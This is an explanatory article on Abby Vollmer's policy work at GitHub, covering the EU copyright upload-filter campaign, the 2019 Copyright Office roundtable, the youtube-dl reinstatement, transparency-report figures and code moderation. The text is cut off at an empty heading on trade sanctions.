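# Abby Vollmer's Career and Policy Work at GitHub

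## Who is Abby Vollmer, and what does the public record show of their career?

Abby Vollmer is a lawyer at GitHub, Microsoft's software-sharing platform, with the title Director of Platform Policy and Counsel. Vollmer works on GitHub's rules for its users and the company's positions on laws that govern platforms. Most of the public record of this work dates from 2018 to 2020 and consists of signed posts on GitHub's company blog, remarks to the US Copyright Office, and press coverage of one disputed takedown.

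Programmers use GitHub to store code, track changes and work on projects together. In a 2021 job notice, GitHub said it had over 56 million users and was the world's largest platform for software developers. The notice was for a Platform Policy Analyst, a more junior post in Vollmer's field, and it describes the work more concretely than any biography of Vollmer does. The analyst would keep up with the law on content moderation (what users may post and what the platform removes) and intermediary liability (when a platform is legally responsible for what its users do), and turn it into guidance for the staff who enforce GitHub's rules. The analyst would also assess how proposed laws would affect developers, contribute to blog posts and amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders to a lawsuit submit to the court), and maintain the transparency reports, in which GitHub publishes counts of the takedown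 and user-data requests it receives. The small policy team was in the same department as the company's lawyers and its trust and safety staff, who moderate content.

As a director, Vollmer does the same work with more responsibility for the rules themselves. GitHub lists four duties on Vollmer's author page: developing the company's approach to content moderation and guiding how staff apply it, developing policy positions, giving legal support when GitHub writes and enforces its content rules, and meeting policymakers. Vollmer therefore advises the company on obeying the law and also argues publicly for changing it. Both roles were visible in November 2020, when GitHub restored youtube-dl, a program for downloading streamed video that it had removed after a complaint from the US record industry. AlternativeTo's *GitHub restores youtube-dl repository, overhauls DMCA claim review process* (2020)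 reported that Vollmer explained why GitHub had had to comply with the complaint, announced a new procedure for reviewing such claims, and promised work on improving copyright law.

### Terms used in the work

Open source software is published under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it. For example, any programmer could copy, alter and share the code of Atom, a text editor GitHub developed. Vollmer has more than once corrected the common misconception that nobody holds rights in open source code. At the US Copyright Office's *Section 512 Study Roundtable* (2019), they explained that open source licensing is a form of copyright. The developer owns the code and uses the licence to permit sharing.

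A repository is a project's folder of code and its history, as stored on GitHub. Most software also relies on dependencies, which are code from other repositories. Vollmer told the Copyright Office that a project may have hundreds of dependencies, potentially under different licences, and can break if one disappears.

Safe harbour is a legal rule that protects a platform from liability for what its users upload, if the platform meets set conditions. If a programmer uploads code stolen from an employer, the employer can sue the programmer, but GitHub is not liable if it has met the conditions. In the United States, section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 sets those conditions.

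The main condition is notice and takedown, in which a platform removes material after a rights holder sends a valid complaint. In the same example, the employer sends GitHub a notice that identifies the stolen files, and GitHub takes them down. GitHub (2019), in a post that Vollmer signed, said that a platform avoids liability if it acts "expeditiously" on a notice that meets the law's requirements. GitHub has some discretion in how it does this. In a 2018 post, also by Vollmer, GitHub said that it publishes the notices it receives and, where possible, asks users to remove only the infringing part of a repository instead of blocking all of it.

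### The dated record

Vollmer's earliest known signed post is GitHub's *EU wants to require platforms to filter uploaded content (including code)*, dated 14 March 2018. It opens with a mock error message in which GitHub refuses an upload to Vollmer's own copy of Atom because the code "could infringe someone's copyright". The post was part of GitHub's campaign over the European Union's copyright reform. Vollmer was therefore at GitHub before Microsoft owned it, since the sale was still in progress that June.

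Several of the 2018 posts that followed had little to do with copyright. On 3 May, Vollmer (2018), in *GitHub open sources its Statement Against Modern Slavery and Child Labor*, presented GitHub's version of a statement that UK law requires certain businesses to publish. It went further than the law by holding suppliers to the same statement. It also mentioned a scheme that steers travelling employees towards hotels with fair wages and benefits. GitHub put the text in a public repository so that other companies could adapt it. On 8 August, Vollmer (2018), in *GitHub anti-bribery and events policies now open source*, announced that GitHub had also shared its rules on bribery and the code of conduct and terms for its events. Vollmer explained that users who lack the time or money to write such policies could start from GitHub's.

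GitHub published *Net neutrality news from India and the US* between those two, on 1 August 2018. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, and the post is a good example of how Vollmer explains law to programmers. The post starts with India, where the Telecom Commission had just approved rules against blocking, slowing or favouring any content. The rules also covered zero rating, the practice of not counting chosen services against a customer's data allowance, and left narrow exceptions for services such as emergency services.

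The post then turns to the United States, where the Federal Communications Commission had repealed its 2015 net neutrality rules. Mike Coffman, a Republican congressman, had signed a petition to undo the repeal and introduced his own bill the same day. Vollmer explained how the three approaches differed legally. The 2015 rules classed broadband under Title II of the communications statute, which treats providers as common carriers. The repeal moved it to Title I, which has lighter regulation. Coffman's bill would have created a new title for it. Vollmer argued that the stake for developers was the freedom to ship software without an internet provider blocking it, slowing it or charging a toll.

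The post ends by directing readers to comments that 190 engineers and developers had filed with the commission, which they could use when talking to policymakers. The March post on copyright has a similar structure. It first explains the law, then asks developers to write to European legislators and offers to put them in touch.

Vollmer also wrote about RightsCon, an annual conference on human rights in the digital age, held in Toronto from 16 to 18 May 2018. On the first day, GitHub took part in a session about technology companies and human rights. The account is in the first person plural throughout and does not include the name of GitHub's speaker, so Vollmer probably attended the session, but this is not certain. Vollmer likewise announced the policies on slavery and bribery without identifying who drafted them, so their own role in the drafting is unclear.

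On 8 April 2019, Vollmer spoke at a US Copyright Office roundtable, part of a study of the DMCA's safe harbour. Vollmer sat on the day's last and largest panel, on developments abroad, with representatives of Google, Facebook, the Wikimedia Foundation, the Motion Picture Association and several publishers' groups. In the transcript, Vollmer mentions having made a few trips to Brussels to speak with policymakers during the negotiations on the EU directive. The transcript is the best evidence of what Vollmer personally did before 2020, because someone other than GitHub recorded it.

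### Titles, and what is missing

GitHub's blog shows an author's current biography on old posts, so the title "Director of Platform Policy and Counsel" under the March 2018 post is not evidence of the title Vollmer held that year. Independent records from the time give other titles. In June 2018, ZDNet's *GitHub*, an article on the EU copyright vote, called Vollmer "GitHub Policy Liaison". In April 2019, Vollmer gave their title at the Copyright Office as Senior Policy Manager.

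Press reports gave Vollmer different job titles in November 2020, when Vollmer's GitHub post *Standing up for developers* (2020) announced the return of youtube-dl. AlternativeTo used "Director of Platform Policy" and The Verge's *Github youtube dl downloader riaa copyright 1201 takedown reinstated* (2020) used "platform policy director", but ZDNet's *GitHub reinstates youtube-dl library after EFF intervention* used "Senior Manager of Policy", which may have been out of date. Vollmer most likely became a director between April 2019 and November 2020, perhaps near the end of that period.

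Vollmer's title was settled by GitHub Universe 2021, the company's annual conference. GitHub's speaker page gives it as "Director of Platform Policy and Counsel", the earliest datable use of "Counsel" for Vollmer. The page's list of duties differs slightly from the blog's, adding "mobilizing developers" and devising advocacy strategies and omitting legal support on content rules. The difference may only reflect the audience, since advocacy is more relevant to developers at a conference than the company's legal work.

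Vollmer's public biographies don't list a law school, an earlier employer or the date they joined GitHub. The post of 14 March 2018 shows only that Vollmer had joined by then.

The author page still listed the same title and duties on 14 July 2026. This is the most recent evidence that Vollmer held the post, but it is not strong, because the page is undated and its text may have been out of date. It is unconfirmed whether Vollmer still held the job in December 2026.

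Vollmer's signed work from the later years is scarce. In *GitHub's developer-first approach to content moderation*, Vollmer described how the company leaves much of the moderating to the people who run each project, but the available listing of that post has no date. When the Internet Archive saved GitHub's *Policy* page in June 2023, the top two posts were by colleagues, including the annual transparency report. Part of Vollmer's job is legal advice on enforcing content rules, which does not normally appear under anyone's name, so the scarcity of signed work doesn't show that Vollmer had stepped back.

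### The policy team

Several other people speak for GitHub on policy, so the company's statements are easy to misattribute. The most senior specialist over the whole period is Mike Linksvayer, who led open source compliance at GitHub before moving to policy. Linksvayer came from Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free copyright licences. A June 2018 ZDNet article, which called Linksvayer Policy Director, shows how the two shared the work at that time. Linksvayer sent the reporter a statement about upload filters, while the article took Vollmer's words from the March blog post. The OECD listed Linksvayer as Head of Developer Policy in 2021, and the Foundation for American Innovation (2025) as Vice President of Policy.

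In 2021, a conference programme on Sched listed Justin Colannino as GitHub's Director, Developer Policy and Counsel, a title one word different from Vollmer's. GitHub seems to have divided policy work between them, with Vollmer covering platform policy and Colannino covering programmers' freedom to innovate and collaborate. The split cannot have been strict, since Vollmer's copyright work largely defended programmers. *Fighting for developers*, on GitHub's policy website, lists "platform responsibility", the area of advocacy closest to Vollmer's title, separately from innovation and open source. It defines platform responsibility as giving developers a safe space that respects free expression, assembly and association.

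Shelley McKinley joined GitHub in 2021 and, as Chief Legal Officer, led its legal, policy, and trust and safety teams, according to a Women's Forum biography. Vollmer's work falls within that remit. By April 2026 there was at least one more layer of management, as GitHub's leadership page listed Dave Green, an Associate General Counsel, as head of several legal teams, including developer policy. None of these biographies gives a reporting line, so Vollmer's exact place under McKinley or Green can only be inferred. Peter Cihon has represented GitHub on AI policy.

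Margaret Tucker works on the subjects closest to Vollmer's. According to the Southern California Linux Expo, Tucker is a Policy Manager at GitHub who works on intermediary liability, copyright and the security of open source software, and she previously held a fellowship serving the White House science office and a research job at Future Tense, a section of the magazine Slate. She has also written about GitHub for specialists in moderation, with Coogan and Pace. They point out that most research on moderation deals with a handful of very large, general-purpose platforms, and they present GitHub as an atypical case with its own lessons.

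The team still works on the subjects of Vollmer's early posts. In 2026, GitHub's *Developer policy update* covered intermediary liability, copyright and transparency reporting. It also explained the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling in *Cox v. Sony* on when an online service is liable for its users' copyright infringement.

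## How did Vollmer defend software developers in copyright law?

Vollmer repeatedly dealt with copyright rules that lawmakers wrote with music and film in mind but that also covered software, because code is copyrighted too.

The first public fight was over the European Union's Copyright Directive, which the European Commission had proposed in 2016. Article 13 of the draft would have made platforms monitor all user uploads for possible infringement. Its supporters wanted to close a "value gap" between what streaming platforms earned from music and video and what copyright holders received. In the March 2018 GitHub post, Vollmer explained that the wording was broad enough to also cover code-sharing sites.

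Most of the campaign was about software, but some of Vollmer's objections applied to any kind of content. She argued that upload filters were a form of general monitoring, which EU law already prohibited, and that they gave platforms a reason to remove lawful material. Small companies might also not be able to afford the filters or the lawsuits that followed.

### Why filters suit music better than code

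A music filter compares each upload with a list of recordings whose owners want to block or earn money from copies. Even this kind of filter makes mistakes. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told the US Copyright Office in 2019 that YouTube's filter had misidentified bird songs and white noise.

Copyright infringement is harder to identify in code. Developers who choose an open source licence want other people to copy their work, so a match between two repositories is often legal. When a program contains code under several licences, a match alone isn't enough to determine which one applies or whether the user has followed it.

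Suppose a developer publishes a small open source component that converts times between time zones, and 300 projects use it. A company copies the component into a commercial product, as the licence allows, and then adds the whole product to a filter's list of protected works. The filter matches the developer's original against the company's copy and removes the original. The next time anyone builds one of the 300 projects, the build fails because the component is missing. Other projects that depend on those 300 can also fail, although nobody has infringed anything. Wrongly blocking a song harms the uploader and the audience, but it doesn't stop other songs from playing.

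The damage would be smaller if the filter only blocked new uploads, as in Vollmer's mock error message. Existing projects could then keep using the old version of the component, but they would miss its updates, including security fixes.

### The campaign in Brussels

GitHub first went to Brussels over the Directive in February 2018. In March, Vollmer announced that the company would help represent developers at a breakfast in the European Parliament, and she asked programmers to write to policymakers and request an exclusion for "software repositories". CREATe's *GitHub call for Article 13 amendments* (2018) recorded that GitHub belonged to Save Code Share, an initiative that had published a white paper on the danger to open source software.

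By April, Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, had both proposed an exclusion, but only for not-for-profit platforms. This did not help GitHub, and most open source development takes place on commercial platforms.

Parliament was due to vote on amendments on 12 September. A week earlier, GitHub held an event in San Francisco for European developers working in the area, with speakers from Wikimedia, Reddit, EFF and the security company HackerOne. In GitHub's *How developers can defend open source from the EU copyright proposal* (2018), Vollmer compared the amendments and judged that those from Marietje Schaake, a member of the Parliament, would protect software best. Schaake's amendments would have limited Article 13 to platforms where people upload music or video, and excluded software archives, software repositories and development platforms.

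Parliament chose a narrower exclusion, for "open source software developing platforms", but dropped the not-for-profit condition. In her next post, GitHub's *What's next for the EU copyright proposal?* (2018), Vollmer warned that software developers who host content outside such platforms might still have to filter it. The more urgent task was to persuade the Council, whose version still had the not-for-profit condition.

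In October, GitHub held an event in Brussels with the software company Red Hat and OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. Vollmer spoke there about how effective developers had been with policymakers and asked developers to press for one more "technical fix". In GitHub's *EU copyright update* (2018), she showed the fix as an edit to the Council's text, with "not-for-profit" struck out. She argued that a platform can be a business without profiting from the open source code on it, since developers who choose an open source licence don't expect royalties. Vollmer admitted that the distinction "isn't intuitive". The distinction is also narrower than it sounds, because popular open source projects presumably bring GitHub paying customers even if nobody pays for the code.

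Another speaker, Roberto Di Cosmo of the software archive Software Heritage, said he "should not be here". He argued that policymakers who understood software would never have put it at risk by accident.

### The exclusion and its critics

Negotiations among the EU institutions stalled in January 2019 and ended in agreement the next month. Vollmer set out the result in GitHub's *The EU Copyright Directive* (2019) as a "diff", a format programmers use to compare two versions of a file. Negotiators had added two words to the exclusion, which now covered open source software "developing and sharing" platforms. They had also exempted software developers from a set of rules on fair payment for authors, because those rules made little sense for code that is given away.

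The final wording is in Article 2(6) of the Directive, which defines an "online content-sharing service provider" as a service with a main purpose of storing large amounts of protected works that users upload and giving the public access to them. The provider must also organise and promote the works for profit. The article excludes some services from this definition, including "open source software-developing and-sharing platforms". Online encyclopedias and educational and scientific repositories are also excluded, but only if they are not-for-profit. Open source platforms have no such condition, so the Council had accepted the change that Vollmer asked for in October. The list of exclusions begins with "such as", which leaves some room to argue that similar services are excluded too.

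Parliament approved the Directive in March 2019, and it entered into force on 7 June, according to WIPO's *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). Article 13 became Article 17 in the final numbering.

Vollmer was not satisfied with the exclusion. Shortly before Parliament's vote, Vollmer criticised laws that consist of a broad definition and a "laundry list" of exemptions, "which only reflect the people who had the means to go to Brussels", in The Next Web's *Inside GitHub's fight to protect devs from EU's disastrous copyright reform* (2019). GitHub was one of those with the means. Vollmer worried about services just outside the exemption, and still wanted legislators to drop Article 13 and rework it. Techdirt had raised the same objection before the exclusion existed, in *EU's Mandatory Copyright Content Filter Is The Zombie That Just Never Dies*. It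 predicted that legislators would rewrite a few definitions to spare GitHub, and called that "no way to legislate".

Vollmer's share of the credit for the result is hard to determine. The Next Web credited GitHub's efforts, led by Vollmer and Tal Niv, the company's Vice President of Law and Policy. Vollmer's own post thanked developers. On a Free Software Foundation Europe mailing list, Imhorst (2019) joked that Microsoft's lobbyists deserved the thanks, then quoted another member, Bernhard Reiter, who saw the exclusion as a sign that legislators had understood the free software movement's own arguments. Reiter specifically mentioned that a non-commercial exclusion is not enough, which was also GitHub's main request. Several groups were making the same case to policymakers who, by Vollmer's account, had not thought about software when they drafted the law.

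### The Copyright Office roundtable

Vollmer spoke at the US Copyright Office's roundtable on section 512, the copyright safe harbour, on 8 April 2019, before the Council had given final approval to the EU's copyright Directive. The Directive was relevant because some American rights holders hoped to copy it. Goldman, who took part in the roundtable, wrote in *Recap of the Copyright Office's Section 512 Study Roundtable* that opponents of section 512 were "aglow" about the Directive.

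Vollmer told the panel that notice and takedown had "generally worked well for us" and that the European approach put the economy and innovation at risk. Vollmer called filtering the "number one problem" and argued that platforms would filter to avoid liability whether or not the Directive used the word. Although GitHub had an exclusion, developers were building many other services without one.

Rights holders responded to the general arguments against filters. Lui Simpson of the Association of American Publishers said that European law already required measures to be proportionate, and that German courts already expected platforms to stop infringing material from reappearing once they knew about it. She agreed that no filter yet worked for every type of content, but saw legislation as a "nudge" towards one. Carlo Scollo Lavizzari, speaking for scientific and medical publishers, had little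 sympathy for start-ups that attract customers with other people's work, and said they should plan for compliance early. Neither addressed Vollmer's example of a false match that breaks a software project. Simpson's concession about the limits of filters supports Vollmer's concern, at least until someone builds a filter that can interpret software licences.

At least one critic of the Directive also disliked GitHub's solution. Rachel Wolbers of Engine, a non-profit that represents start-ups, apologized to "my friends over here with Wikimedia and GitHub" and said that exceptions for particular companies and industries give them an advantage over future competitors. Vollmer had made a similar point to The Next Web a few weeks before.

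Alec French, a lobbyist who has long represented creators but was speaking for himself, wanted the United States to adopt Europe's distinction between large and small platforms. He would have reserved the safe harbour for start-ups and companies that connect people to the internet. Vollmer replied that one of the lead European negotiators had asked whether anybody fitted the small-business exception, and that people had struggled to find an example. Vollmer also said that GitHub had 31 million users and 100 million projects, and that cutting off people's ability to build software together was as serious as cutting off their access to a website.

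Kevin Amer, the Copyright Office's Deputy General Counsel, then pointed out that the safe harbour is voluntary and that companies that join it receive valuable protection from damages. Amer asked whether this eased the concern about cutting people off. Vollmer accepted that the system was voluntary but did not regard lost access as "fair collateral damage". Users can dispute a takedown by filing a counter-notice, but GitHub received very few of these compared with the number of takedown notices, and Vollmer suggested that some users might not know they could file one. This only partly addressed Amer's question, which was about internet providers that disconnect repeat infringers, because Vollmer was mostly describing the removal of code. Another panellist, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, pointed out that the providers Amer had in mind weren't on the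 panel.

The Copyright Office published its report on section 512 on 21 May 2020. It was the first government study of how well notice and takedown worked, according to the American Intellectual Property Law Association's announcement, *Copyright Office Calls for Changes to Section 512 Safe Harbor System* (2020). The Office concluded that the balance Congress intended had been "tilted askew". A law firm's summary, *US Copyright Office Issues Long Awaited Report on the DMCA Safe Harbors*, explains that the tilt favoured internet companies over rights holders. The Office nevertheless advised against "any wholesale changes" and suggested points for Congress to adjust, including the rules on repeat infringers and on how much a platform must know before it has to act.

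The report therefore rejected Vollmer's view that the system was working well, but did not recommend replacing the system. Techdirt's *Does The US Copyright Office Not Know That Copyright Policy's Main Stakeholders* (2020) criticized the Office for weighing the interests of platforms against those of rights holders and leaving out the public.

### youtube-dl and section 1201

Five months later, GitHub was itself criticised for removing a program, youtube-dl. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, had demanded the removal in October 2020. The Freedom of the Press Foundation quoted the RIAA's claim that the program's "clear purpose" included copying and distributing music videos and recordings without permission, and replied that many reporters and archivists relied on it.

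youtube-dl contained no music, but the RIAA complained that the program's tests, which check that it works, linked to commercial music videos. The RIAA's main complaint was under section 1201 of the DMCA, which bans tools for getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. It argued that youtube-dl got around a lock on YouTube's videos, which it called a "rolling cipher".

In the GitHub post announcing the program's return on 16 November, Vollmer explained that the company had first complied because Section 1201 can make it illegal to distribute such a tool even if people also use it lawfully, and a platform has to follow even laws it considers unfair. Section 1201 claims made up less than two per cent of the copyright takedowns GitHub processed.

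EFF, which represented youtube-dl's maintainers, disputed that the takedown procedure applied. Section 512 concerns infringing material, and EFF accused the RIAA of "shoehorning" a section 1201 claim into it. GitHub may still have had reason to be careful, because if youtube-dl had been an illegal tool, GitHub would have been distributing it, whichever section the notice cited.

GitHub changed its mind because of new technical information. For some videos, YouTube's page contains a short piece of code that calculates a number and sends it back to YouTube's servers, which then start the video. EFF explained in a letter to GitHub that any program able to run this code, whether a web browser or youtube-dl, gets the right number. The video doesn't have the encryption that subscription services use. So youtube-dl was using YouTube's mechanism as intended and had no technical protection to bypass.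 The maintainers also replaced the links to music videos, although EFF considered the links lawful. GitHub had already restored one fork, a separate copy of the project, after its owner made similar changes.

Vollmer's post also announced a new procedure for section 1201 claims:

- Technical experts, including outside specialists where appropriate, check that the project really does get round a lock in the way the claim describes.
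- Lawyers check that the claim doesn't go beyond the law.
- If the claim is ambiguous, the repository stays up unless there is clear evidence of a violation.
- If the claim passes, GitHub contacts the owner, and tries again if there is no reply, before removing anything.
- After a removal, owners can still export the rest of their project's data where the law allows.

GitHub also promised one million dollars for a defence fund to help open source developers on GitHub fight unwarranted section 1201 claims. A developer who contests a takedown risks a lawsuit against a much richer opponent, and the new procedure alone would not have covered legal fees. Vollmer also encouraged developers to contact the Copyright Office, which was then reviewing exceptions to section 1201, as it does every three years.

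EFF reported that GitHub now recognised that section 1201 accusations "don't make valid takedowns under section 512", but Vollmer's post didn't concede this. Under the policy she announced, GitHub would still accept such claims and remove projects, but only after a stricter review.

Many users thought GitHub had given in too easily. ZDNet wrote that the company had "egg on its face" and reported that GitHub had warned users they could lose their accounts if they kept uploading copies. In the forum thread *youtube-dl has Received a DMCA Takedown from the RIAA*, one user asked why GitHub hadn't requested changes before disabling the project. Another doubted that GitHub could have, since distributing the program in the meantime would be illegal if the RIAA was right.

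The first user made the stronger argument. EFF's explanation relied on how YouTube's page works, which GitHub's engineers could presumably have checked before removing anything. The new procedure requires that check and gives the owner a chance to respond before removal. Vollmer defended the original decision as a legal duty, but the changes suggest that GitHub could have investigated more than it did.

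Legitimate uses alone would not have saved youtube-dl. The day after GitHub restored it, a reader of the Linux news site LWN commented that GitHub had not restored widevine-l3-decryptor, which the reader thought had similar fair uses (pabs, 2020, *youtube-dl repository restored at GitHub*). That program targeted Widevine, Google's video encryption system, so EFF's argument that there was no lock would have been much harder to make for it.

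### Platform liability after *Cox v. Sony*

On 25 March 2026 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold any online service responsible for its users' infringement. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over copying by its subscribers. Cox already had a poor reputation among rights holders, and at the 2019 roundtable a music publishers' representative complained that it had failed to enforce its own 13-strike policy for repeat infringers.

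The Court ruled for Cox on contributory infringement, the doctrine that can make one party liable for helping another infringe. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. The decision was unanimous, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor wrote separately to argue for keeping a broader test, under which a provider could also be liable for materially contributing to infringement.

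GitHub is plainly not a service tailored to infringement, so it probably faces less risk from contributory infringement claims than it did when Vollmer defended the safe harbour in 2019. It still has reasons to follow notice and takedown, and in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most providers to do so for the extra protection. The Supreme Court's ruling also concerned infringement by users, not section 1201's separate ban on distributing circumvention tools, so a complaint like the one against youtube-dl would raise much the same legal questions today.

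## What is known of Vollmer's work on content moderation and trade sanctions?

Vollmer's signed posts describe in detail how GitHub moderated content between 2018 and 2021, but they give less evidence of what Vollmer personally decided. On trade sanctions, Vollmer's only documented role is publishing GitHub's figures.

### The approach Vollmer described at RightsCon

At RightsCon in May 2018, GitHub led a discussion on writing a site's rules together with its users. In the company's post about the session, Vollmer offered GitHub as an example of "a transparent, democratic process". GitHub keeps its rules in a public repository, where anyone can suggest changes, but "democratic" is a generous description because GitHub makes the decision. Margaret Tucker, Vollmer's colleague, said in 2025 that GitHub allows 30 days for comments on substantive changes, and that many commenters just point out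 typos or unclear wording.

Vollmer's post also described how GitHub limits removals. Anyone who wants material taken down must meet detailed requirements. If the material is illegal only in some countries, GitHub blocks it only there (geo-blocking). The post also mentioned that GitHub publishes notices and seeks partial removal before blocking a whole repository.

Suppose a Russian agency objects to one file in a repository of 500. GitHub would check the request and, if possible, ask the owner to deal with that file. If GitHub had to block anything, it would block it only in Russia, and it would publish the agency's letter.

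In another post that month, Vollmer listed three checks GitHub makes on a government request. The request must come from an official agency, an official must have sent a notice identifying the content, and the official must specify what makes the content illegal in that country. None of these checks tests whether the law is just, so a properly written demand under a repressive law would pass. Geo-blocking and publication limit the harm but don't prevent it. Under GitHub's current government takedown policy, posting a notice implies no judgment about its merits.

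Some evidence suggests that Vollmer edited these rules directly. In March 2019, Vollmer's GitHub account merged a change to the public explanation of government takedowns, adding that GitHub notifies users when it geo-blocks their content. The same account later proposed documenting that GitHub also notifies users when it acts on a government's report under its terms of service, according to Ecosyste.ms, which indexes activity on open source projects. Both changes are small, but they show more of Vollmer's own role than the posts announcing company policy do.

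### Human rights law as the standard

Vollmer justified this approach with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. In a post of 14 May, GitHub (2018) cited Article 19, which protects free expression, and Article 20, which prohibits war propaganda and incitement to hatred. The treaty allows governments to limit expression if the limits are set out in law and necessary, for example to protect other people's rights. It binds governments, not companies, so GitHub adopted the standard voluntarily. Speakers at RightsCon had pointed out that a company can apply this standard to users everywhere without imposing one country's norms on the rest.

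The post described GitHub's submission to David Kaye, the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, who had visited the company's headquarters earlier that year. According to Kaye's report to the UN Human Rights Council, 29 non-state bodies made submissions. Only one was a company, which must have been GitHub. Kaye also spoke with several other companies.

When the report came out, Vollmer compared it with GitHub's practices in a post on 30 May. GitHub (2018) noted that Kaye had cited its submission on how companies should handle government requests. Kaye also advised governments against laws requiring "proactive" monitoring or filtering of content. That advice was useful to Vollmer in the campaign against upload filters, and she pointed out in the post that a European Parliament committee would vote on the copyright proposal on 21 June.

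The report relied partly on GitHub's description of its own work, so Kaye's support is not an independent assessment of the company. Vollmer acknowledged that the report was mainly about social media platforms with large amounts of hate speech and misinformation.

In 2019, GitHub contributed to a report on free assembly and association online by another rapporteur, Clément Voule. In *Our contribution to the United Nations report on free assembly and association*, Vollmer explained that developers can associate on GitHub without being in the same place or working at the same time. The post presented clear rules, appeals and limits on removal as ways to protect these rights. Freedom of association arguably describes what is at stake on GitHub better than freedom of expression alone, since suspending the person who runs a project also disrupts everyone else working on it.

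EFF's "Who Has Your Back" report, a more independent source, rated companies on how they handle removals. Vollmer announced in *GitHub scores high in content moderation report* that GitHub had earned five of six stars. GitHub's weak point was transparency about the outcomes of appeals. GitHub first published figures on appeals against its own rules in its transparency report for 2020.

### What the transparency reports count

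Vollmer signed GitHub's *2018 Transparency Report* (2019) and *2019 Transparency Report* (2020). The table compares the reports' main figures with the latest ones from GitHub's *Transparency Center* and TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*.

| | 2018 | 2019 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notices processed | 1,799 | 1,762 | 2,661 (2025) |
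| Projects taken down after those notices | 11,971 | 14,366 | 47,228 (2025) |
| Requests for user data | 114 | 261 | 577 (2024) |
| Times GitHub disclosed user data | 73 | 189 | 500 (2024) |

Between 2019 and 2025, copyright notices rose by about half, while the number of projects taken down more than tripled. Takedowns can grow faster than notices because one notice may cover a popular project and thousands of forks. August and November accounted for almost half of the projects taken down in 2025, which TorrentFreak took as a sign of a few bulk complaints.

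GitHub has also grown. Removals affected about 0.012 per cent of its repositories in 2018 and about 0.009 per cent in 2025, based on the 518 million projects GitHub reported that year.

Vollmer made the same kind of comparison for 2019. TorrentFreak, which still called Vollmer "senior manager of policy", quoted their remark that 14,320 projects "may sound like a lot" but were about a hundredth of a per cent of the total. The percentage is a fair measure of how common takedowns are, but it's less useful as a measure of harm because it counts a widely used component the same as an abandoned copy.

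Government takedowns were much rarer. In 2018, GitHub received nine requests based on local law, all from Russia, and blocked nine projects there. The next year it processed 16 requests, which affected 54 projects. Eight requests came from Russia, six from China and two from Spain.

GitHub can seldom tell users when it gives their data to the authorities, because courts often attach gag orders that forbid it. The company could notify users in only seven of its 73 disclosures in 2018 and seven of 189 in 2019. The 2018 report described the rising share of gag orders as surprising. A year later, Vollmer's report explained that gag orders usually come with criminal cases, and that only 3.1 per cent of the 2019 requests were civil. US rules allowed GitHub to publish only a range for the number of national security requests, which was 0 to 249 in both years.

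### What the counts leave out

The counts can't show how many removals were wrong. In 2019, GitHub received 37 counter-notices and retractions, about two for every hundred copyright notices. Most of the other removals may have been justified, but an unjustified removal that nobody contests looks the same in the data as a correct one.

The number of projects that "stayed down" is also misleading. It includes projects that are still online because their owners removed only the disputed material, as Vollmer explained in GitHub's *2020 Transparency Report* (2021). The same report says that the youtube-dl takedown, which GitHub later reversed, caused a large spike in removals because the project had over 12,000 forks. Yet GitHub counted only 120 projects as reinstated in 2020, so most of the forks can't have been among them.

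GitHub did not count incomplete notices in these reports, so the reports don't show how many requests it turned away. In 2025, the company said it received thousands of automated, incomplete or inaccurate notices.

Changes in how GitHub collects data can also look like changes in behaviour. Claims that a project gets round a technical lock rose from 63 in 2020 to 645 in 2025. The early figures were estimates from a keyword search. In 2022 GitHub added questions about circumvention to its complaint form, and many more people then ticked the box for it. GitHub's *Exploring an increase in circumvention claims in our transparency data* (2024) attributed the abrupt increase to the new form, but the form does not explain the further 41 per cent rise between 2024 and 2025. GitHub attributed the 2025 record to "a few very large takedowns", but those would better explain a rise in projects removed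 than a rise in claims.

### Why code may need different moderation

In November 2021, Vollmer argued that GitHub must consider a "complicated web of interdependencies" when it restricts content. Vollmer wanted lawmakers to recognise that platforms differ, instead of writing every rule for the largest social networks.

At FOSDEM 2025, a conference for open source developers, Tucker expanded the argument with two more reasons why code is different, besides the risk to dependent projects. Programmers often write similar code independently because there are only so many ways to tell a computer to do something. The same program can also help an attacker break into a system and help a researcher protect it. In 2021, GitHub clarified that it allows such security research, but not code that someone is using in an active attack.

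GitHub therefore uses several measures short of removal. It can ask for a clear label, show a warning before people open a project or make the project harder to find. It can also restrict the owner's account while leaving the code available. GitHub doesn't edit users' code itself, so it often has to work with the owner to fix a problem.

Tucker's example of a last resort was GitHub's takedown of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Over about three years, an attacker using several false identities gained joint control of the project and inserted a back door, a hidden way into computers running the software. GitHub took the project down because it couldn't reach the people in charge and didn't know who was involved. After contacting the genuine maintainer, GitHub let them choose how to restore the project.

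GitHub staff also made this case in a research article, *Nuances and Challenges of Moderating a Code Collaboration Platform* (Tucker, Coogan and Pace, 2024). Vollmer is not an author, but the article's subject is close to that of their 2021 post. All of these writers worked for GitHub, which benefits if lawmakers treat it more leniently than social networks. But the distinction has some support outside the company. *Code as Content* (2025), a law journal article, also separates code from communication and finds that moderating each raises different core concerns.

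The argument is weaker for material on GitHub that isn't working software. Of the 44 projects GitHub blocked at Russia's request in 2020, 36 were gists, which are small pages for sharing text or snippets of code. Other programs are less likely to depend on a gist than on a full repository, so the case for leaving gists online rests more on free expression.

### Trade sanctions and the licence for Iran

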